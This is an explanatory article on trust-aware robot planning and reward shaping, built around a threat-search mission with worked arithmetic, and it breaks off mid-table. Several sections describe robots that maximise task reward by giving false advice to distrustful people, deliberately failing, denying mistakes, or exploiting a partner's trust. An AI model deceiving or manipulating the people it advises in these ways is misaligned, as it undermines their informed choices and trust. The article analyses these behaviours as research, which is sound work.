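# Reward shaping for trustworthy robots in sequential human-robot decisions

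## What trust, reward and reward shaping mean in a sequential task

Trust-aware robotics is a branch of human-robot interaction research in which the robot considers a person's trust in it when planning. The robot estimates that trust, predicts how its next action will change it, and uses both to choose what to do. Reward shaping is one way to influence the choice. The designer adds a term to the score that the robot maximises, so that behaviour that earns trust raises the score. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) contains a small example with fixed numbers, which a reader can use to work out most of the basic ideas by hand.

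### The search mission

A person and a robot search a town for threats, one site after another, fifteen sites in all. Before they set out they have an intelligence report with a rough estimate of the danger at each site. The robot enters a site first, scans it and arrives at a sharper estimate. It then advises the person either to put on protective gear or to go in without it. The person decides, goes in, and finds out whether there was a threat, which also settles whether the advice matched the facts. Then they move on to the next site. (The idea goes back to Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*.)

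The gear is heavy and slow. Going without it is quick, but a threat will then hurt the person. Guo and colleagues put numbers on the four possible outcomes, and they weight health loss at 1 and time at 0.2:

| Outcome at a site | Health loss | Time cost | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, gear on | 1 | 300 | 61 |
| Threat, no gear | 100 | 50 | 110 |
| No threat, gear on | 0 | 250 | 50 |
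| No threat, no gear | 0 | 30 | 6 |

The last column is 1 × health loss + 0.2 × time cost. The *task reward*, meaning the score for the job itself, is the negative of that column, so a robot that maximises reward minimises that total. The follow-up paper, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), swaps the words "health" and "time" when it explains the symbols. The numbers are the same in both papers, but only the 2021 labels make sense, because a person in full gear does not lose 300 points of health.

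Now let d be the probability of a threat at a site. The expected costs are

- with gear: 61d + 50(1 − d) = 50 + 11d
- without gear: 110d + 6(1 − d) = 6 + 104d

The two lines cross where 44 = 93d, at d ≈ 0.473. The robot should recommend gear when d is above that value and going in without it when d is below. The threshold depends on the weights as much as on the danger. Halving the weight on time lowers it to about 0.23, so a robot that misjudges how much its partner minds the delay can give bad advice even when its scan is perfect.

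In the simulations, d is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A person who always wears the gear then loses 55.5 points per site on average, and a person who never wears it loses 58. A team that knew d exactly and always chose the option with the smaller average loss would lose about 45. So if the person follows the robot's advice, the robot can reduce their loss by roughly ten points per site compared with always wearing the gear.

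### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether the person listens depends largely on trust. Both Guo papers use the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The search mission involves both, since the person does not know what is inside the site and may get hurt there.

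That definition treats trust as an attitude, while other researchers have defined it as a willingness to take a risk or as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See distinguish trust from *reliance*, which is what the person does, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also influence behaviour. A searcher might trust the robot completely and still leave the gear off because it is hot and there are nine sites to go. A robot that observes only whether people follow its advice therefore has an imperfect measure of their trust.

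*Trustworthiness* is a property of the robot that doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts it. It covers the robot's competence, its honesty and its regard for the person's goals. In the search mission, competence means estimating danger accurately. At a site where the true danger is 0.5, with the settings Guo and colleagues used to compare the robot's policies, the intelligence report is typically off by about 0.25 and the robot's scan by about 0.07. An accurate scan doesn't guarantee honesty, because the robot can still recommend the opposite of what the scan implies.

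Much of the literature on modelling trust leaves out honesty. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard scheme in which trust between people rests on ability, integrity and benevolence, but it models only ability, on the grounds that people will not expect deception from a robot that shares their measure of success. That seems a fair assumption about what people expect, but it does not guarantee that a robot will not deceive them once trust is one of the quantities it plans around.

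Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the robot can do. *Overtrust* is trust above that level, and *undertrust* (Lee and See write "distrust") is trust below it. Overtrust typically leads to *misuse*, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust typically leads to *disuse*, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits these could have brought. Calibrating trust can therefore mean lowering it as well as raising it. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, ask for slightly more than calibration. In what they call "justified trust", the robot's abilities meet the person's expectations and the robot also communicates enough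 for the person to understand its behaviour.

Chance can make a person trust a robot more or less than it deserves. In the search mission, Guo and colleagues count a recommendation as a success when it matches what the person finds at the site. At a site with d = 0.3, the right advice is to skip the gear, but three times in ten a person who follows it will meet a threat unprotected, and the robot's record will include a failure even though it did nothing wrong. In a narrow range, between d = 0.473 and d = 0.5, wearing the gear is the better advice even though the site is more likely than not to be empty, so the best advice will usually count as a failure.

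### The mission as a decision process

To plan across fifteen sites, the robot needs a formal description of the whole problem. The standard one is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists the parts of an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each transition, a discount factor and a starting point.

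A *state* summarizes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. "Markov" means that the summary is complete, so given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. In the 2023 version of the mission, the state consists of two running totals, one for the person's good experiences with the robot and one for the bad, and an update rule raises one or the other after each site. This is a big simplification because the totals record only past successes and failures. Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that trust in a search team also shifts with factors such as proximity and awareness of the situation, even when nobody has made a mistake, and that the amount of trust a task *requires* changes during a mission.

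The *actions* are the robot's two possible recommendations. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For example, "recommend gear whenever the scan gives a danger above 0.473" is a policy that ignores trust.

The *discount factor*, γ, says how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. By the usual convention, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states, a reward k steps ahead is worth γ^k times its face value. Here γ = 0.9, so an injury that costs 110 at the fifteenth site weighs only about 25 in the robot's planning at the first. (Guo and colleagues discount because the future is uncertain. When they score a finished mission, they add up the costs without any discount.)

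The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state to the end of the mission. For the best possible policy, value satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where r is the reward at this site, s′ is the state at the next one, and V on the right-hand side is the value with one site fewer to go. The first term inside the brackets is about gear and threats. The second is where trust comes in, because trust is part of s′.

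The robot cannot observe a person's trust directly, so part of the state is hidden. This makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the robot works with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state. Chen and colleagues build their robot this way and infer trust from what the person does. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses an especially simple hidden state, in which trust is either high or low.

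Suppose a robot infers a person's trust from whether they follow its advice. A high-trust person follows it 90% of the time and a low-trust person 40% of the time, and the robot starts with even odds between the two. If the person follows the advice once, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high trust to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69. Following it a second time raises the probability to about 0.84, and a refusal after that would lower it to around 0.46. In the search mission, Guo and colleagues have the robot track trust mainly through its own record of successes and failures. This is easier, but it requires knowing in advance how strongly the particular person reacts to each.

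Because the mission has two decision-makers and the MDP has only one, the 2023 paper starts from a two-player *Markov game*. In each round, both players observe the state, and the robot chooses its action using its policy π. The person sees that action and then chooses their own using a policy f, which depends on both the state and the robot's action. The two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward, which is the same for both in the search mission. In textbook versions, the players move at the same time, which is the special case where f ignores the robot's current action.

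A game is generally much harder to solve than an MDP. Guo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that f is fixed, which makes the person part of the environment from the robot's point of view and allows single-player methods to be used. Garrido-Merchán states that if the other players' policies do not change, the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP. If those players also carry a memory that the remaining player cannot see, such as trust, it faces a POMDP.

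With a fixed f, the person's trust can change, but the way trust and advice determine their action can't. This assumption would fail if, for example, the person noticed around site six that the robot was using its advice to manipulate them and began to read every recommendation differently. The robot's plan would then be optimal for the way the person used to respond.

### Why a sequence differs from a single decision

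When a task has only one site, trust is a fixed input. The person will follow the robot's recommendation with some probability, and there is no later choice for the recommendation to affect. When there is a second site, the recommendation at the first helps determine whether the person follows the next one.

Some made-up but reasonable numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose tomorrow's site is nearly safe, with d = 0.06, so that going in without gear has an expected cost of 12.2 and gearing up has one of 50.7. Suppose also that a bad recommendation today would cut the chance that the person follows tomorrow's advice from 0.8 to 0.6. That adds 0.2 × 38.4 ≈ 7.7 to tomorrow's expected cost, or 6.9 after discounting. If today's danger is 0.45, today's two options differ by only about 2, so a robot that plans one site at a time ignores the larger effect.

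The table-clearing task of Chen and colleagues has the same structure. A robot arm picks up objects one by one, and the person can stop it each time. Success earns a reward of 1 for a water bottle, 2 for a can of fish and 3 for a wine glass, and the team gets nothing for an object if the person intervenes. A short-sighted robot reaches for the glass first because it has the highest reward, and a wary person intervenes, expecting the robot to break it. A robot that plans ahead starts with the bottles, where failure carries no penalty, and leaves the glass until the person trusts it more.

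Under the formula for V, the robot has a reason to move trust towards whatever level yields the lowest future costs. Whether that level is high depends on what distrustful people do, so planning ahead is not quite enough to make a robot earn trust.

### Reward shaping

If the task reward R alone does not produce the conduct the designer wants, the designer can add a *shaping reward*, an extra term F. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent trains on R + F but the designer judges it on R alone. Shaping rewards were originally meant to speed up learning. An agent that learns by trial and error may take a long time to find a reward that comes only at the end of a task, and small rewards along the way can guide it. They can also mislead it. In a well-known experiment from 1998, a simulated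 cyclist that was rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards without ever reaching the goal. That failure prompted Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, to work out which added terms leave the best policy unchanged. Trust researchers have since used shaping rewards for a different purpose. Guo and colleagues compute the robot's policy directly from a known model of the mission, so they have no slow learning to speed up, and they add the extra term to change what the robot does.

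## Modelling how trust changes and how people act on it

To reward a robot for earning trust, a designer has to specify what earns it. The robot estimates trust from its own record using a *trust dynamics model*, a formula for how trust changes after each success or failure. A *trust-behaviour model* then uses that estimate to predict what the person will do with the robot's next piece of advice. If either model is wrong, the robot will plan around wrong predictions of the person's behaviour.

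### Counting good and bad experiences

Both Guo papers take their trust dynamics from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). In this model trust is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval with two adjustable parameters. One parameter, α, is the person's running total of good experience with the robot, and the other, β, is the total of bad experience. A success adds w^s to α and a failure adds w^f to β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

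expected trust = α / (α + β)

For the search mission, Guo and colleagues set w^s = 10 and w^f = 20. Someone who starts at (50, 100) has an expected trust of 0.33. A success moves them to (60, 100), or 0.375, and a failure moves them to (50, 120), or 0.294. Reaching 0.5 would take five successes in a row, and a success at all fifteen sites would raise their trust only to 0.67.

The size of the totals matters as well as their ratio. A person at (5, 10) also has a trust of 0.33, but a single success takes them to 15/25, or 0.6. So α + β indicates how firmly the person holds their opinion.

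Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces earlier experimental findings about trust. One is *continuity*, meaning that current trust depends heavily on trust a moment ago. The model has this property because each update only adds to the existing totals.

Another is *negativity bias*: failures usually move trust more than successes do. Oddly, the example above doesn't show it. From (50, 100) a success adds 0.042 and a failure takes away 0.039, even though w^f is twice w^s, because a person with little trust has little left to lose. At (100, 50), where trust is 0.67, a success adds only 0.021 and a failure takes away 0.078. Guo and Yang work out the general condition. With D = α + β, failures have the larger effect when

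α/β > w^s(D + w^f) / [w^f(D + w^s)]

which for these weights and a total of 150 means a trust above about 0.35. Below that level the model predicts a slight positivity bias.

The model also yields *stabilisation*, because the same update moves a large total less than a small one. A failure that costs 0.078 at (100, 50) costs only 0.009 at (1000, 500). If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

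r·w^s / [r·w^s + (1 − r)·w^f]

With the search mission's weights, trust settles at 0.67 for a robot that is right 80% of the time and at 0.82 for one that is right 90% of the time. If we interpret trust as a person's estimate of the chance that the robot is right, the model predicts that people will permanently undertrust every fallible robot whenever w^f exceeds w^s.

A drawback of the Beta model is that its totals don't depend on the order of successes and failures. Experiments by Desai and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that early failures led to much lower trust than late ones. In the Beta model, an early failure lowers trust more at the time, but by the end of the mission, trust in a robot that failed at site 1 is exactly the same as trust in one that failed at site 14.

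The robot also needs a rule for what counts as a success. Guo and colleagues count advice as a success when it matches the facts, and their 2023 paper allows for partial success. Given a performance p between 0 and 1, α grows by w^s·p and β by w^f·(1 − p). In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) instead count advice as a success if following it would have given the person a higher immediate reward than doing the opposite. With the search mission's rewards, the two rules give the same result at every site if the person weights time at 0.2, as the robot does. For someone who weights time at 0.4, the penalty for meeting a threat is 121 with gear and 120 without. Under the immediate-reward rule, that person would count every recommendation of gear as a failure, including the ones that spared them an injury.

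Even when a person and a robot want the same thing, disappointing results can keep the person's trust low. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a pair who were both extremely averse to risk, and the person's trust was still generally very low. The robot recommended whatever was best on average, but the person judged it by what actually happened, and at lower risk levels the caution mostly looked like wasted time.

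Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on existing data from 39 people, each of whom worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and reported their trust after every one. The drones detected threats with a reliability of 70, 80 or 90%. The Beta model's average error (root mean square) was 0.072 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 0.101 for an older model by Lee and Moray that predicts trust from its previous value and recent performance, and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a Bayesian network model by Xu and Dudek. The comparison was not entirely fair to OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang gave all the models only the robot's performance history, and OPTIMo was built to use the person's interventions too.

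### Linear and two-state models

Chen and colleagues learned their trust dynamics from 222 people who watched a robot clear a table online and answered a short questionnaire after each object. Their model is *linear-Gaussian*, which means that trust in the next round comes from a normal distribution centred on

a × (trust now) + b

with a separate a, b and spread for each kind of event. "The robot moved the glass" is one event and "the person stopped the robot at the glass" is another. The model can therefore learn that a success with a wine glass counts for more than a success with a bottle, whereas in the Beta model every full success adds the same w^s. In the fitted model, trust rose after successes and fell after failures, more steeply the higher it had been. It stayed level or dipped slightly when the person intervened.

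This model doesn't keep a running total. Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 1.2 for a success, on a scale from 1 to 7. A success then moves trust from 3 to 3.6, whether it comes in the second round or the two-hundredth. People don't seem to work like that. In Chen and colleagues' own later experiments, the same success raised trust more when it came early.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* uses a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as an unseen state that switches between high and low with certain probabilities. This is cruder than representing trust as a number, but unlike the others, the model includes what the robot tells the person after a failure. Participants played hospital workers who had to count medicines and get them delivered. In each of 60 trials, they either sent a robot off alone or steered it by remote control. A robot on its own succeeded 75% of the time, earning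 50 points, and lost 100 when it failed. Steering by hand earned a guaranteed 30. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long one that included the remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake. The researchers recruited 19 people, dropped three who did not seem to be taking the task seriously, and pooled data from the remaining 16 to estimate a single set of probabilities.

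Nearly everyone started out distrustful (the estimated probability of low trust was 0.94). A success never lowered high trust, and it moved a low-trust person to high trust with a probability of 0.21, so recovery took nearly five successes on average. After a failure, the outcome depended on the message:

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
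| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |

Denial protected existing trust best, and only the long explanation did much to rebuild trust. The paper advises against denial when the robot really was at fault, but a robot rewarded for keeping trust high and not for honesty would choose denial.

Even if all 16 participants had sent the robot out every time, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message, so the gap between 0.10 and 0.04 could easily be chance. Each trial also used a robot with a new name, so any trust that carried over was trust in the fleet. Sending the robot out alone earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half of what steering by hand earned. High-trust participants still sent it on all single-room deliveries and 91% of the harder ones. They may have wanted to avoid steering,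 but judged by score they overtrusted the robot, and a message that repaired their trust would have lowered their scores.

### What a distrustful person does

Write t for expected trust. In the *disuse model*, the person follows the advice with probability t and otherwise uses their own judgement. In the search mission, Guo and colleagues base that judgement on the intelligence report. If the report puts the danger at d̃, a person who ignores the robot wears the gear with probability d̃. So when the robot recommends gear,

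P(gear) = t + (1 − t)·d̃

In the *reverse-psychology model*, the person follows the advice with probability t and otherwise does the opposite. When the robot recommends gear, P(gear) is t, whatever the report contains.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a third form, the *bounded-rationality disuse model*. It keeps the probability t of deferring to the robot, but a person who doesn't defer now thinks about costs. They choose action a with probability

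q(a) = exp(κE[R(a)]) / Σ exp(κE[R(a′)])

where E[R(a)] is the reward that they themselves expect from a and the sum runs over all the available actions. This is the *softmax* rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain. The chance that the person takes a recommended action is then t + (1 − t)·q(a). The constant κ measures how rational the person is. At 0 they flip a coin, and at high values they almost always choose the better option. It has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. With the search mission's payoffs, where the options often differ by 25 points or more, κ = 1 already describes a nearly perfect chooser.

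To compare the models, take a person with a trust of 0.33 whom the robot has just advised to wear gear:

| Chance that they wear it | Report puts danger at 0.2 | Report puts danger at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Reverse psychology | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bounded-rationality disuse (κ = 0.05) | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The models differ most in the right-hand column, where the robot and the report agree. In that case, the reverse-psychology person goes in unprotected two times out of three, contrary to all the information they have.

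The models also differ in how much influence the robot has. This influence can be measured as the chance that the person wears gear when the robot advises it, minus the chance when the robot advises against it. In both disuse models the difference is t, so the robot has no influence at zero trust. In the reverse-psychology model it is 2t − 1, which is zero at a trust of 0.5 and −1 at zero trust. At −1, the robot can steer the person perfectly by recommending the opposite of the intended action.

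### Whether people really do the opposite

The evidence for the reverse-psychology model is thin. Guo and colleagues support it with a single reference, MacDonald, Nail and Harper's *Do people use reverse psychology?*, which is about the people who use the tactic. In that study, about two in three people reported using it on others, according to Simply Psychology's online explainer *Reverse Psychology*. Somebody who tells a stubborn friend "don't bother coming" to get them to come is using reverse psychology. The robot's model has to describe the friend, who does the opposite of what they are told, which psychologists call *anticonformity*.

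Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013), in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, review why people anticonform. The motives they discuss are a wish to restore a freedom that seems under threat and dislike of whoever is applying the pressure. Doubt about the adviser's competence is neither of these. Anticonformity can also be very rare. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, a group of actors gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and 984 responses gave participants an opportunity to move away from the group's position. Only one did, and Nail and colleagues think that it may have been a mistake. In about 63% of responses on the critical trials the participants ignored the group and answered for themselves, which is much closer to disuse. (Asch's participants were dealing with people, of course, and had no robot to resent.)

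When there are only two options, doing the opposite of what a robot recommends is sensible only if you believe it does worse than a coin toss, for example that it is wrong two times out of three, and you have nothing better to go on. But most people who give a robot a low rating probably mean that they don't know whether it's any good, and in the search mission they have the intelligence report to go on.

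Data from Bhat, Shi and colleagues allow a rough check of the two models. In the condition with the lowest trust, average reported trust was 0.42, and participants followed 28.2 of 40 recommendations, or 70%. The reverse-psychology model predicts about 42%. The disuse form can produce 70% if people's own judgement agreed with the robot about half the time, which seems plausible. This comparison treats reported trust as a probability, so it isn't conclusive, but the gap is large, and agreement was also well above trust in the other conditions.

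Bhat and colleagues still used the reverse-psychology model for the robot in their 2022 experiment, but they ended the paper by calling for other models. The Michigan group's later studies use the bounded-rationality disuse model.

### Measuring trust

All of these models need data on trust, and the most direct way to get it is to ask people. Bhat, Shi and colleagues' participants moved a slider between 0 and 100 after every site, while the mission clock was paused. This gives a curve of trust over time, but a real search team would have no such pause, and as Guo and Yang point out, people doing urgent work may not have enough attention to report their trust. The slider screen also reminded participants of the recommendation, their choice and whether there had been a threat. This helps them remember, but it may also lead them to rate the last outcome. Trust would then look more responsive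 to single successes and failures than it is. A single rating also can't distinguish doubts about the robot's sensors from doubts about its honesty. *TIP* (2023), which extends the Beta model to teams with several people and robots, explicitly assumes that people communicate trust as a single value and report it truthfully.

Questionnaires can measure more aspects of trust. Chen and colleagues used four questions by Muir about how predictable the robot is, how far the person can count on it, how much faith they have in it for similar situations and how much they trust it overall. But they then averaged the answers into one score, which loses most of the extra detail. Bhat, Shi and colleagues gave a nine-question version at the end of each mission. A rating at the end doesn't show how trust changed during the mission, so two people may give the same final score even if one's trust rose and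 the other's fell.

The alternative is to watch what people do. The robot can count interventions in real time without disturbing anyone. But behaviour depends on the stakes as well as on trust. People let Chen and colleagues' robot move the water bottles even when they hardly trusted it, because dropping one would do no harm. A model in which interventions depend on trust had a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of −153.4, compared with −156.4 for a model that ignores trust. The trust-based model has at least three more parameters, and the usual penalty for three extra parameters would roughly cancel its three-point gain.

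Under the disuse model, the robot learns more about a person's trust from their choice when it recommends something they probably wouldn't have chosen themselves. If the person's own judgement would agree with the advice 80% of the time, someone with a trust of 0.9 follows it 98% of the time and someone with a trust of 0.3 follows it 86% of the time, so the robot can hardly tell them apart. If their own judgement would agree only 20% of the time, the figures are 92% and 44%.

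### Fitting the model to one person

People differ in how much they trust a robot at the start and how strongly they react to what it does, so the Beta model has four numbers to fit for each person: α₀, β₀, w^s and w^f. Call the set θ. Guo and Yang choose the θ that maximises

Σ log Beta(tᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) + log P(θ)

The sum runs over the person's trust reports tᵢ and is high when θ makes those reports likely. The prior P(θ) measures how common each value of θ was among earlier users of the same robot. It keeps the estimate sensible when the new person has given only a few reports. As more reports come in, the estimate increasingly reflects that person.

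The error of 0.072 came from collecting ten reports at the start and one every ten trials after that. Asking every second trial cut it to 0.059, and asking every 25th raised it to 0.085. Shortening the initial period from ten reports to five made less difference, raising the average error to 0.076, presumably because the prior from the other 38 people strongly influenced the estimates. Bhat and colleagues' 2022 study used reports from the first 20 sites and updated the fit every five sites thereafter, with a larger average error of 0.127. The whole search mission has only 15 sites, so a robot would have to treat its partner largely as an average of the people who came before.

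The model of how people act on their trust also has to be fitted, and it is hard to tell distrust from a dislike of delay. Bhat, Shi and colleagues have the robot track trust with the Beta model and learn from the person's choices how they weigh health against time. This works only as well as the trust estimate, and the Beta model does not fit everyone. Both Michigan datasets included participants whose trust fluctuated too much for the model to follow, and a few whose trust stayed low whatever the robot did.

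## Finding what the task reward teaches the robot, and adding a trust bonus

Before adding anything to a robot's reward, a designer can work out what the robot would do without the addition. In the search mission this takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the answer depends on how the robot models a distrustful person. Honest advice earns the most task reward under the disuse model, but under the reverse-psychology model the robot earns more task reward by misleading anyone whose trust is below 0.5.

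### When false advice scores better

Take again the nearly safe site with d = 0.06, where the expected cost is 12.2 without gear and 50.7 with it. Suppose the person's trust is 0.3 and the robot uses the reverse-psychology model. If it honestly advises against gear, the person follows the advice three times in ten and puts the gear on otherwise, so the expected cost is

0.3 × 12.2 + 0.7 × 50.7 ≈ 39.1

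If it falsely recommends gear, the person leaves the gear off seven times in ten:

0.3 × 50.7 + 0.7 × 12.2 ≈ 23.8

The lie saves about 15.4 points. In general, false advice saves (1 − 2t) × |44 − 93d|, where the second factor is the difference between the costs of the two options. The saving is positive whenever trust is below 0.5, however dangerous the site is.

The lie is not obviously a fault, because the robot and the person have the same goal and the lie gets the person through the site faster. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour manipulation and argue that it could eventually harm the partnership, for example by leading the person to stop using the robot. That seems right, but the model leaves this harm out. The modelled person never works out what the robot is doing, and distrust never makes them harder to steer. The task reward counts only injuries and time, so a designer who objects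 to the lie has to add something to the reward that discourages it.

Under the disuse model, by contrast, honest advice is better. A person who doesn't follow the robot uses the intelligence report, so false advice can only raise the chance of a wrong choice. At d = 0.06 and a trust of 0.3, honest advice beats false advice by 0.3 × 38.4 ≈ 11.5 points, whatever the report contains.

Planning ahead makes the problem worse. With reverse psychology, the robot can get the person to take the better option with probability t by being honest or 1 − t by lying, and it will use whichever is larger. Averaged over all danger levels, a later site then costs about

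45 + 23 × min(t, 1 − t)

That comes to 53 at a trust of 0.33 or 0.67, and 57 at 0.5. The robot does worst with a person who half trusts it, so when trust is already low, the robot gains by lowering it further.

### The first simulation

Guo and colleagues confirmed this in their first simulation by computing the robot's best recommendation at different sites of the 15-site mission, for many combinations of good and bad experience (α and β). With the task reward and the reverse-psychology model, the robot switched between honest advice and its opposite along the line where α equals β, which is a trust of 0.5. They found the same reversal in their 2023 follow-up, at a first site where the robot's scan put the danger at 0.06.

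At every site except the last, the line was shifted slightly, so the robot also misled people whose trust was a little above 0.5. This happens because a failure changes trust more than a success does. Starting from (75, 75), a success raises trust to 0.53 and a failure lowers it to 0.44. The robot's reward depends on how far trust is from 0.5, and a failure moves it away faster. The shift disappears at the last site because there are no later sites to prepare for.

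With the disuse model there was no reversal, and the robot always preferred more trust to less. But this result depended on the robot treating its own scan as the truth, which led it to expect that the person would do better by listening to it. When Guo and colleagues had the robot treat the intelligence report as the truth instead, it preferred low trust, because the person would then rely on the report.

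### The same problem in other tasks

Chen and colleagues found something similar in their table-clearing task. The team would lose 9 points if the robot arm dropped the wine glass, which it was likely to do, and nothing if the person stepped in. When the person trusted it too much, the robot deliberately failed with the water bottles first, losing a point each time, so that the person would intervene when it reached for the glass. The arm could not speak, so it had no more direct way to warn the person. The person ended up with a more accurate view of how the robot would handle the glass but a less accurate view of how it handled bottles. The robot lowered trust because it really was bad at part of the job, not as reverse psychology.

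A robot can also mislead people when its goals differ from theirs. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a person and a robot who set a table over two rounds. Both want plenty of plates on it, but each would rather the other did the carrying. If the robot expects the person to take its actions at face value, it brings one plate in the first round and none in the second. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two plates. Compared with the robot carrying all four plates itself, the robot scores 2.8 instead of 2.4, the person scores 2 instead of 4, and the table has three plates instead of four. If the person already has good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot, and also realises that it may be trying to influence them, misleading the person no longer works and the robot carries all four plates.

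Learning from data doesn't remove the problem either. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated a version of the card game Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and states what they are, and the robot's partner decides whether to challenge. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises the partner. It learned its policy from 8,000 recorded games in which the advice had been random. When its reward depended only on the cards, it learned to give false advice to distrustful partners, who then made the right call 73% of the time, compared with 53% under random advice. But the researchers had programmed the simulated partner to tend to reject advice when trust was low. The robot learned to exploit that tendency, so the study adds no evidence that people have it.

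With a different model of the person, the task reward can teach the robot the opposite lesson. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) models a distrustful supervisor who watches the robot more often and stops it sooner when it does something unexpected. A stopped plan carries a large penalty, so even without a trust bonus, the robot has a reason to begin with less efficient plans that look sensible to the supervisor and switch to more efficient, more surprising ones after it has earned trust.

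### The trust bonus

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is to keep the task reward and add a bonus:

reward at site k = task reward + λ(k), if the robot's action raises trust

In the simulations, the robot earns the bonus when its advice matches what the person finds at the site. Guo and colleagues kept the task reward and added the bonus to it, because Chen and colleagues had shown that maximising trust alone can harm performance.

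To see how large λ has to be, go back to the site with d = 0.06 and a person with a trust of 0.3. Honest advice will prove correct 94% of the time and false advice 6% of the time. The bonus therefore favours honesty by 0.88λ, while the lie saves 15.4 points on the task. Ignoring later sites, the robot will be honest if

λ > 15.4 / 0.88 ≈ 17.5

The threshold falls as trust rises, and is zero when trust reaches 0.5. It also varies by site, from 19.7 at d = 0.94 to 23.6 at d = 0.6. It is higher at d = 0.6, even though there is less to lose, because honest advice proves correct only 60% of the time, so the bonus is barely different for honest advice than for a lie.

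Guo and colleagues set λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)), which starts high and fades quickly. The last column below gives the lowest trust at which honesty pays when d = 0.06, again ignoring later sites:

| Site | Bonus for correct advice | Honesty pays above a trust of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

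So at a trust of 0.3, the bonus is large enough at the first two sites but too small from the third onwards, unless the honest advice has raised trust by then.

A robot that looks ahead needs a somewhat larger bonus than these figures suggest. If a person starts at (50, 100), misleading them at the first site also lowers their expected trust at the second by about 0.07. If the robot is going to mislead them there too, the lower trust saves it another 1.5 points after discounting, and smaller amounts at later sites.

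When Guo and colleagues recomputed the robot's policy with the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most states as long as several sites remained, including states with trust slightly below 0.5, where it had previously lied. At site 15 the robot was manipulative again, because the bonus there is worth 0.04 points and the robot is back to maximising only the task reward.

### What the bonus costs

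In the second simulation, Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 whole missions for each combination of settings. They varied the reward, the person's initial trust, the accuracy of the robot's scan, the behaviour model the robot assumed and the model the person actually followed. The scores below are total task rewards without the bonus, and scores closer to zero are better. Unless stated otherwise, they are for the more accurate robot.

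If trust starts at 0.67, the bonus has little effect, because honesty is already the best policy when trust is above 0.5. With a *contrarian* person (one who actually follows the reverse-psychology model), the average score goes from −798 to −801, which is within the noise of the simulation, and average final trust goes from 0.60 to 0.63. The bonus mainly helps in missions where a run of bad luck pushes trust below 0.5.

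Trust can fall even when the robot is honest throughout. With danger levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, the more likely guess about a threat is right about 75% of the time, and with w^s = 10 and w^f = 20 that record moves trust towards 0.6. After fifteen sites of honest advice, trust that starts at 0.67 falls to 0.63, and trust that starts at 0.33 rises to 0.48. A bonus for correct advice can't be expected to raise final trust above these levels, because it doesn't make the robot better at spotting threats.

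The results are less comfortable when trust starts at 0.33:

| Robot | Score with a contrarian person | Score with a disuse person | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes reverse psychology, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
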